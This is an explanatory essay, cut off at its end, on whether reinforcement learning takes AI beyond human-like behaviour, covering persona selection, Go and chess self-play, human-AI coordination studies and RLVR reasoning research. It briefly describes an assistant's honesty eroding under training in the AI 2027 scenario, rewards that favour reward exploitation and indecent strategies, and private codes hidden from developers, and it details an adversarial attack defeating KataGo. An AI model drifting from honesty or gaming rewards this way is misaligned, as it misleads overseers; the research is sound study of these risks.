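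Anthropic's tests suggest that training affects more than the Assistant's replies. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message instead of answering it. In the message, the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless dice problem and a request for code to help poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences may have carried over into other text, or the whole network may have acquired them. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that a trained model is still purely a predictor.

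The theory's prediction about further reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Marks and colleagues accept that programs such as AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal with no human character to draw on. But they expect training on language models to reuse existing characters because that is easier than building something new, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms and wings. They did not find that the theory worked less well in 2025, when companies greatly increased post-training, but they think it could become less accurate if that training grows much larger or covers very unfamiliar tasks.

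### No example of a kind superhuman mind

Some critics accept that persona selection works for present models but expect it to fail for superhuman ones. Human text contains no writing by a superhuman mind, so a base model has no such character to select. Iain Banks's Culture novels describe benevolent superintelligences, but only as Banks imagined them. A story about an AI takeover can't teach a model that imitates it how to take over the world, and a story about a kind superintelligence can't show how such a mind would reason about problems that no person understands.

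One critic described how training might weaken the parts of a model that learned to predict people, even as the model improves. Suppose its reasoning is, on average, about as good as the best human writing. By chance, some of its attempts will be better than that and others worse. The parts that learned to predict people will contribute more to the worse attempts, because those resemble text that people wrote. Rewarding the better attempts would then strengthen whatever else produced them.

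Defenders answer that the motives training had already strengthened could persist as a model's abilities grew, so it wouldn't have to invent a new character on becoming superhuman. Developers could keep alternating between training for ability and training for character. They could also write the missing examples. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about AI systems that behave admirably, especially stories that show traits few human characters have, such as comfort with being switched off. They cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better.

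The character's behavior might also change while its description stays the same. A commenter on the Anthropic essay pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development in which training for long tasks gradually distorts a helpful and honest assistant. Honesty remains part of the model's self-concept, but comes to allow convenient turns of phrase and claims the model isn't sure are false. A superhuman model could in principle keep the decency it learned from human text, but only if the rewards that made it more capable left that decency intact.

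### What the reward leaves open

In a 2024 LessWrong post, Chris Leong asked, *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* One commenter argued that the label "reinforcement learning" matters less than how tightly the training signal constrains behaviour. For example, a two-legged robot might be trained in a simulator to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. If the reward depends on every step it takes, the robot will probably learn to walk much as its designers intended. If it is rewarded only for reaching the top, it might learn to walk there, or it might exploit a fault in the simulator to launch itself across the landscape. A designer could even construct rewards that change a network exactly as imitation would.

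Prediction constrains a language model at every word, whereas a reward at the end of a long task constrains it very little. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates the difference. For most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. A task that can only succeed or fail gives at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

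bits for the whole attempt, where p is the chance of success. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, and only 0.08 when p is 1%. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, prediction provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token. For an attempt of a million tokens, the ratio is at least 3 million. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a bit about whether a plan worked may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers can also give partial credit.

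Byrnes uses estimates like these to argue that reinforcement learning has changed models only a little. Even if it used half of the training compute, he writes, it might supply 0.01% of the information and, unless the learning rates differ greatly, 0.01% of the changes to the network. A commenter questioned the figure for changes to the network. When an attempt succeeds, training typically raises the probability of every token in it, so a single bit of reward can change the network in thousands of places.

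The same lack of information is also concerning, because the reward doesn't specify how the model should succeed. A model trained on human text tries human-like approaches first, but the reward will favour whatever succeeds more often, even an approach no decent person would use.

The writer who gave the mountain example thought this danger had a practical limit. A learner with nothing else to guide it would almost never reach a distant reward, so it would learn nothing. Successful systems have some other structure, such as the rules of a game or a pretrained model, that narrows what they might do. Byrnes objected that MuZero had enough structure to learn and still found chess strategies that nobody could have predicted from its code. The writer agreed, but said the game still made it safe to assume that MuZero would not develop ambitions outside chess. An agent that can use the internet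 and spend money has no comparable boundary.

Another writer who replied to Leong pointed out that a model trained with less reinforcement learning might need to be more capable overall to be equally useful, and greater capability brings its own risks. That writer would especially reduce training that leads to strategies people wouldn't think of or understand, and training on results that the model can fake. Process-based training, in which people judge the individual steps, might be safer, but it needs a lot of skilled human labour.

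Four factual questions divide these views:

1. Does a system that learns without human examples develop strategies that people can't follow, or mostly ones that are unfamiliar at first?
2. Does reinforcement learning give a language model reasoning abilities that its base model lacked, or does it make existing abilities more reliable?
3. Can a penalty for moving away from human behaviour keep a model within the human range while it learns to earn more reward?
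4. Do the failures of today's models come from reinforcement learning, or from the human text they learned to imitate?

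## Does learning without human examples produce strategies people cannot follow?

People call an AI system's strategy "alien" for different reasons. It may be unfamiliar. It may be hard to understand, so that people can't tell why it works or when it will fail. Or it may be incompatible with what people expect and want, so that it goes wrong when people are involved. A strategy can have one of these features without the others. For example, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the commentators but was harmless. Driving on the wrong side of the road is dangerous even though it is easy to understand.

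Most of the evidence comes from games and simulations. In Go and chess, people have learned a good deal from programs that taught themselves, but those programs had weaknesses that people did not find in years of use. Self-play has worked much less well in tasks that AI systems do together with people.

### What Go players learned

If superhuman Go programs played in a way people couldn't follow, human players would have gained little from them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for gains in 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman open-source program that learns through self-play:

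quality = 100% − (win rate of KataGo's best move − win rate of the player's move)

If KataGo's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's would win 52%, the player's move scores 97%.

The quality of human play in Go hardly changed between 1950 and 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. In the older games, the first new move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. In the later games, the gap shrank to 0.09 points because new moves improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by 0.60.

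Professionals seem to have learned something general enough to use in new positions, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. When the researchers removed the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. It rose too in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, which a memorised sequence wouldn't cover.

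The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so it can't prove that the programs caused the change. But a sudden rise after 66 nearly flat years is hard to explain without them. The score also comes from KataGo, so it partly measures how far players have come to choose the moves KataGo rates highly. KataGo is much stronger than any person, though, so a higher score probably also reflects better play.

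Learning from such programs may also be getting easier. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that some models can now explain their moves in English, whereas Go professionals had to work out the reasons from the moves and win rates. However, such an explanation may not match what actually produced the move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but its network represents many concepts that human players use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether simple formulas could recover human concepts from the activity inside the network, including whether a player still has both bishops and whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. The formulas could recover many of the concepts at least partly, and most became recoverable after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

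The overlap with human chess knowledge was incomplete. Late in training, AlphaZero's network became less like the chess engine Stockfish in how it evaluated threats and valued pieces. AlphaZero also tried openings in a different order from the one in which people historically adopted them. And even if a formula can recover a concept from the network, the network may not use that concept to choose moves.

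A later experiment looked for the part of AlphaZero's knowledge that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started with positions in which two late versions of the program preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve advanced ideas. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

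v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. Such a vector represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds something that the plan avoids.

The researchers kept only the vectors that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't already learned them. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those vectors fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

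Four of the world's best players (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then each tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's answers, with the lines it had calculated, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
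|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster immediately developed White's bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to the same square. Although the detour appears to waste a move, the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster followed the explanation easily and called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

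Other ideas were harder to teach. Scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* describes a concept that involves giving up material to gain space while leaving the king less protected than usual. One player found AlphaZero's move for it before the lesson but chose a different move in a puzzle afterwards. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played a more familiar one. Human players usually try to win quickly and avoid complications in which they might blunder, whereas AlphaZero's training does not reward faster wins.

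The experiment was small and had no control group that studied other difficult puzzles. Some of the improvement may have come from expecting surprising answers, though grandmasters already look for such moves. A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose only teachable concept vectors, which made the players more likely to succeed. Many of the discarded vectors were probably familiar or useless. The results show that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but the experiment didn't measure how much of the rest is beyond them.

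### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Go professionals and enthusiasts had trained with KataGo since 2019. They had learned to follow much of its play, but as far as researchers know, nobody had noticed that a simple trick could beat it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the trick by training a second program to beat KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed, and the attacker learned only from its own moves in their games. The attacker could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

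The first successful attack exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the restricted version and found a more serious flaw. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

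More search reduced the problem without removing it. At 4,096 simulations per move, the unrestricted KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of games. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

The attacker is a poor Go player that even amateurs beat. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied its games and carried out the attack without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

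People can therefore follow the winning strategy easily, but they hadn't understood how KataGo evaluates whether a group of stones is safe. Its evaluation was right in nearly every position from normal games, so people had little reason to suspect that it would fail so badly in others.

### Is self-play to blame?

To repair the flaw, KataGo's developers changed its training in December 2022 so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions containing such rings. By the following May, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. After the researchers trained it further, it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 simulations per move.

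*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three stronger defences. The first was the KataGo developers' own repair after another year of training. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new program trained from scratch with a transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's convolutional one.

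| Defence | Simulations per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All three attackers used a version of the ring. The researchers also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. An attacker could get it to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position prevented it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move but worked less well when it searched more.

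Self-play is a plausible explanation, because both sides use the same network. If the network rates a ring as safe when it isn't, the side that could attack it has no reason to try, and the game never exposes the mistake. An outside opponent that played differently might have exposed it early.

A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, though. After seeing many rings in training, KataGo defeated the attacks it had trained against but lost to slight variations that people find no harder to handle. Systems that learn from human data, such as image classifiers and language models, show similar failures to generalise when someone deliberately searches for inputs that defeat them. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might be responsible, because they may learn a rule about small areas of the board that fails for large groups. But the transformer also lost,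 so convolution is unlikely to be the main cause.

Neither study attacked a program of similar strength that had learned only from human games, which would be the most informative test. Human games might not have helped much, since good players rarely let a large ring get captured, so their records would contain few examples. The evidence suggests that self-play did not expose the weakness and that the limits of neural networks made it hard to repair.

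Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of opponents, or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In theory, an equilibrium strategy has no weakness of this kind.

### Why self-play suits competition better than cooperation

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against anyone. Let v be the result a player gets when both sides play their equilibrium strategies, and let u(π\*, b) be the result of playing the equilibrium strategy π\* against an opponent who plays b. Then

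u(π\*, b) ≥ v for every b.

If the opponent could push the player's average result below the equilibrium value v by switching to some strategy b, the opponent would gain exactly what the player lost. The opponent would then have a reason to switch, so the original pair of strategies would not have been an equilibrium. A program that found an equilibrium strategy through self-play would therefore not need to know anything about people, because however strangely they played, they could not bring its average result below v. KataGo's losses show that real programs can remain far from this ideal, but the theory explains why self-play is a sensible method for Go.

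The guarantee that a person's mistakes won't hurt the agent disappears when the two share a reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games in which an AI agent moves first and wrongly expects the person to make the best possible reply. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points, but the person's mistake leaves both with 1.

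Cooperation can fail even when nobody makes a mistake, because there may be several equally good ways to cooperate. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and both drivers get 1 point if they pass safely.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

An agent that trains with copies of itself can settle on either side of the road and score a perfect 1. If nothing in training favours one side, about half of all training runs will produce an agent that keeps right, and those agents will score 0 in a country where people keep left. Self-play scores don't reveal this problem, and more practice with copies only strengthens the habit.

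Agents that train together can develop conventions much stranger than a choice of side. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players give one another limited hints about their cards. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play. The code works well between those agents, but a human partner would take the hint to be about colour.

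### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested how much this matters in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The five kitchens present different problems, such as a narrow space where the cooks get in each other's way, or a counter that divides them so that neither can finish a soup alone.

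The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. They used one model as a training partner for a reinforcement learning agent. The other, which the agent had never trained with, stood in for a person during testing. They also tested agents that had trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents.

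The agents trained without human data scored very highly when paired with agents like themselves and much worse with the simulated person. The agent trained with the imitation model scored far better with the simulated person, and agents that only copied people usually scored in between. The simulated person's lack of skill wasn't the only cause of the low scores, because another agent, trained with the test model itself, scored well above the self-play agents with the same imperfect partner. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, with real people.

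An agent that plans for a partner who plays perfectly can coordinate badly with a person. In one failure, a person stands near a finished soup and the dishes, while such an agent stands by a pot that needs another onion. The fastest plan is for the person to turn back and fetch the onion while the agent delivers the soup. But the person goes for a dish, as most people probably would. The agent also goes for a dish, and no one adds the onion.

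Training with an imitation of people helped, but it didn't make the agents flexible. A few hours of recorded play can't include everything a person might do. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes trying out the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including those trained with a human model. When a player did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, some agents stood still in a corner and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again, although they could still have made soup.

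### Driving among people

Driving has many conventions besides which side of the road to use, and mistakes are more serious. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers on 200 short traffic scenes recorded on real roads. A car earned a reward only for reaching its destination, and the simulator removed it if it crashed or left the road. Some agents learned through self-play alone. Others also received a small penalty for departing from an imitation model trained on 30 minutes of human driving.

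The researchers then tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes. In one test, copies of the same agent drove every car. In the other, the agent drove one car and the rest repeated what the human drivers had done.

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Reached destination among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play only | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
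| Self-play with a pull towards human driving | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

Drivers trained by self-play alone handled copies of themselves fairly well but crashed three times as often among recorded human drivers. In the training scenes, they collided in 40–65% of cases when their path crossed another car's. Training agents to also stay close to human driving nearly halved collisions with recorded drivers in new scenes and helped more cars reach their destinations. One reason was that these agents kept more distance from other cars. An agent that has only met copies of itself can drive very close to them, because they react exactly as it would.

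On the new scenes, the combined method was no better than imitation at avoiding collisions with recorded drivers, but it reached its destination much more often. Training among recorded human drivers also helped without any imitation. Agents trained this way with ordinary reinforcement learning collided with recorded drivers in 19.5% of new scenes, compared with 27.3% for agents trained by self-play.

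Recorded drivers can't brake or swerve, so the simulation probably overstates how often such agents would collide with real drivers. It also can't show how people would respond to an odd driver, who might make them hesitate or take risks. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the collision rates, since all the agents faced the same unresponsive traffic.

The same approach had already worked in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. An equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player there, because two opponents can combine against a third. Cornelisse and Vinitsky cite two projects on the game by Anton Bakhtin and his colleagues. They give the first, a 2021 project that learned Diplomacy from scratch, as an example of how self-play agents struggle with people when a game has several equilibria. They credit the second, a 2022 project that added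 a pull towards human play, and related work with producing strategies that fit human conventions better.

### Learning to cooperate without human data

If the trouble comes from practising with only one kind of partner, practising with many kinds might solve it without human examples. One method is to train agents to follow different conventions, then train another agent to work with all of them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study with 25 people in which an agent trained this way scored higher in an Overcooked kitchen than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

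That agent still had to train in the kitchen where it would work. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well. They first trained a group of agents, each through self-play in many computer-generated kitchens, and kept early, less skilled versions as well as the finished ones. They then trained a new agent with all of these as partners. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner.

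The researchers paired the agent with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored significantly higher than agents trained by five other methods, even though four of those methods had trained their agents on the test kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating to work with.

Varying the kitchens did not stop the self-play agents in the group from developing different habits. In one position, some preferred to move left with an onion, while others preferred to go up to the pot. In a simpler task, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play across many layouts did well until it met a new partner in a new layout, where it scored about half as much as the agent that had also practised with varied partners.

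These results weaken the claim that cooperation with people requires human data. They don't show that human data is useless, because none of the methods tested with people used it. Overcooked is also a forgiving game, since a partner who goes the wrong way wastes a second or two, and the agent can use that time to find out what the person is doing.

### What this means for acting among people

An agent can learn to adapt without human examples, but it can't work out arbitrary conventions by reasoning or by practising with copies of itself. These include which side of the road people drive on and what a hint means in a card game. It has to learn them from people, either through its training data or by watching them after it starts work. Watching may be enough in a kitchen, but at a road junction the first wrong guess could cause a crash, so the agent needs to know the convention beforehand.

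Developers also need to test such agents with people or with good substitutes for them. The self-play drivers crashed more often than the imitators among recorded human drivers, but they would have looked safer if the researchers had tested them only among copies of themselves.

In all these cooperative experiments, the agents shared their partners' goal or at least had no incentive to harm them. The failures came from mismatched expectations, so the results provide little evidence about agents with goals people don't share.

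Language models start with human conventions, unlike the agents that learned to cook and drive through self-play, but they could lose those conventions in later training. If models practised mainly with copies of themselves and were rewarded only for results, they could develop private codes like the one in Hanabi, and developers would have no reason to look for these codes based on the models' scores.

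## Does reinforcement learning take reasoning beyond the base model?

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them abilities that their base models lacked. In experiments on small models, it has mostly made them reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. Even so, a model that is more reliable at each step can finish long tasks that its base model would almost never finish, because those tasks need many steps to go right.

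In 2026, AI systems also proved theorems that no person had managed to prove. Those systems relied on much more than reinforcement learning, so the proofs are better evidence of what AI can do than of which part of its training made it possible.

### Learning from a group of answers

Developers use several similar algorithms for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A widely used one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

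1. **Sample.** The model writes a group of answers to the same question, choosing each token according to its current probabilities.
2. **Check.** A program gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. **Compare.** The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. **Update.** Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A cap limits how much one update can change.

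Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. But if all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that question.

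Every token in an answer gets the same advantage because the program checks only the result. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that when a solution includes a mistake and then corrects it, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of this method is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*. The researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit a model, partly because people who write out a solution often omit the checking and second thoughts that led to it. They therefore skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model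 had put its reasoning and answer in the required places, not on how it reasoned.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average for human competitors.

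The model also began to reason at greater length, eventually writing hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answered. It checked its work more often and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more. Both answer length and accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. Bilingual people do this too, so it is at most a small step outside the human range of behaviour, but it shows that a habit can drift when the reward ignores it. When the researchers trained a successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly worse at its tasks. (Whether written reasoning stays truthful is a separate question.)

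DeepSeek-R1 also learned from thousands of examples written in a more human, conversational style, and went through further training for general use. This made it far better at following instructions. It scored 83.3% on one test, against 46.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It also became better at competitive programming. In mathematics, it scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the AIME, at 79.8%, but lower on a Chinese olympiad, at 78.8% against 88.1%. The training of the two models differed in too many ways to attribute the lower score to the conversational examples, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero was clearly at no great disadvantage in mathematics without them.

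### Closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started with a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, while AlphaGo Zero, despite the similar name, started with random parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement, as the original AlphaGo did. The "Zero" in its name refers only to the absence of human reasoning examples after pretraining.

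The pretraining text contained plenty of reasoning. Guo and colleagues say that it included a large amount of mathematics and code, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. A program that wrote random tokens would almost certainly not have earned a reward for a correct answer in five million attempts. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could begin with random play because every game of Go has a winner, even when both sides play badly.

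AlphaGo Zero also learned from a search that looked further ahead than its network could. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such search and learned only from complete answers it wrote itself, so it could find a new approach only by happening to write one. Whether it can go beyond its base model therefore depends on what the base model might write over many attempts.

### One attempt or many

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

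pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves problem A 60% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Afterwards, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 1% | 30.5% | 96% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

With 256 attempts, the untrained model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. The trained model is better for someone who will read only one answer, but someone who can generate hundreds of answers and reliably find the right one is better off with the untrained model.

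Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

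In mathematics, a model given many attempts might reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On one set of school-level problems, each model had solved 25 of these. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's score there. The base model also gave high probabilities to the solutions its trained version wrote, though the researchers tested this on only two competition problems.

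Imitation did better by this measure. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Copying widened the range of problems a model could solve and reinforcement learning narrowed it, whereas in Go people credit reinforcement learning with discovery and blame imitation for the limits. However, DeepSeek-R1 is a far larger model and had itself learned through reinforcement learning.

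Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examined how training changes a network's parameters. The change in each layer can be written as a sum of simple components. Earlier research had found that keeping only the largest component preserved nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. Ye and colleagues compare this component to a switch that turns on abilities the model already has. This fits the findings of Yue and colleagues, but a small change to a network can still have large effects, and we can't tell from its size whether the resulting solutions are new.

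### When reliability becomes a new ability

A solution can be so rare in the base model's output that nobody would ever see it. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. The chance of a complete proof is about one in a million, so the chance of getting at least one in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only 0.02%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the chance of a complete proof becomes 36%. The base model could already do every step, but a test with 256 attempts would make the proof look like something only the trained model can do.

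Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution given enough attempts, so they care about success within a practical number of attempts. By that standard, making a model more reliable could extend what it can do on long tasks. Their experiments mostly used problems with short solutions, which small base models already had a fair chance of solving. The experiments don't show whether much more reinforcement learning would let a trained model overtake its base model.

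### How training loses rare solutions

Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers can also make a model stop producing some of them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces this loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of containing no right answer, and the model then learns nothing from the group. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model's parameters and makes its answers less varied. The model may stop producing the rare solution before it has done so often enough for training to reinforce it.

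Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on olympiad-level problems. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop close to the variation between training runs. But in a separate set of 3,000 problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points on those the base model rarely solved, between about 0.2% and 10% of the time.

Zhou also tried a remedy that changed the training on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. The new method stopped rewarding answers to those problems and instead penalised the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The resulting model did better on both measures, with a pass@1 of 29.0% and a pass@256 of 73.0%. The remedy preserved rare solutions without finding many new ones. On problems that the base model almost never solved, both trained versions still produced almost no correct answers. Zhou's experiments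 cover only mathematics and one model family, so the explanation needs testing on other subjects and models.

### Training for longer

Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can first narrow a model's abilities and later widen them. In the three-move game, training likewise favoured the common move A before the rare but better move C. Yao and colleagues explain that once a model plays A nearly all the time, its average reward is close to what A earns, so A has little advantage left and an occasional success with C counts for more. The switch never happens if C has meanwhile become so rare that the model doesn't try it.

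They also point out that rewarding a right answer lowers the probability of every other answer, including other right ones, while penalising a wrong answer spreads its probability across the alternatives. Their method learns only from answers that score below the group's average. In their experiments, it improved accuracy while keeping most of the base model's variety.

According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the chip company's ProRL project showed that training for many more steps can expand what a model can solve. After thousands of steps, however, progress slowed and performance sometimes got worse. NVIDIA's next project, BroRL, increased the number of answers the model writes for each question. This should help with rare solutions. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, a group of eight has about an 8% chance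 of containing a right answer, and a group of 512 has about a 99% chance.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 tasks, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It reports average pass@1 improvements of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The gains show that reinforcement learning can keep improving a small model for a long time, but pass@1 doesn't measure whether the model solved problems it could not have solved before this training. The model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so it did not start from human text alone.

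### Helping a model with problems it never solves

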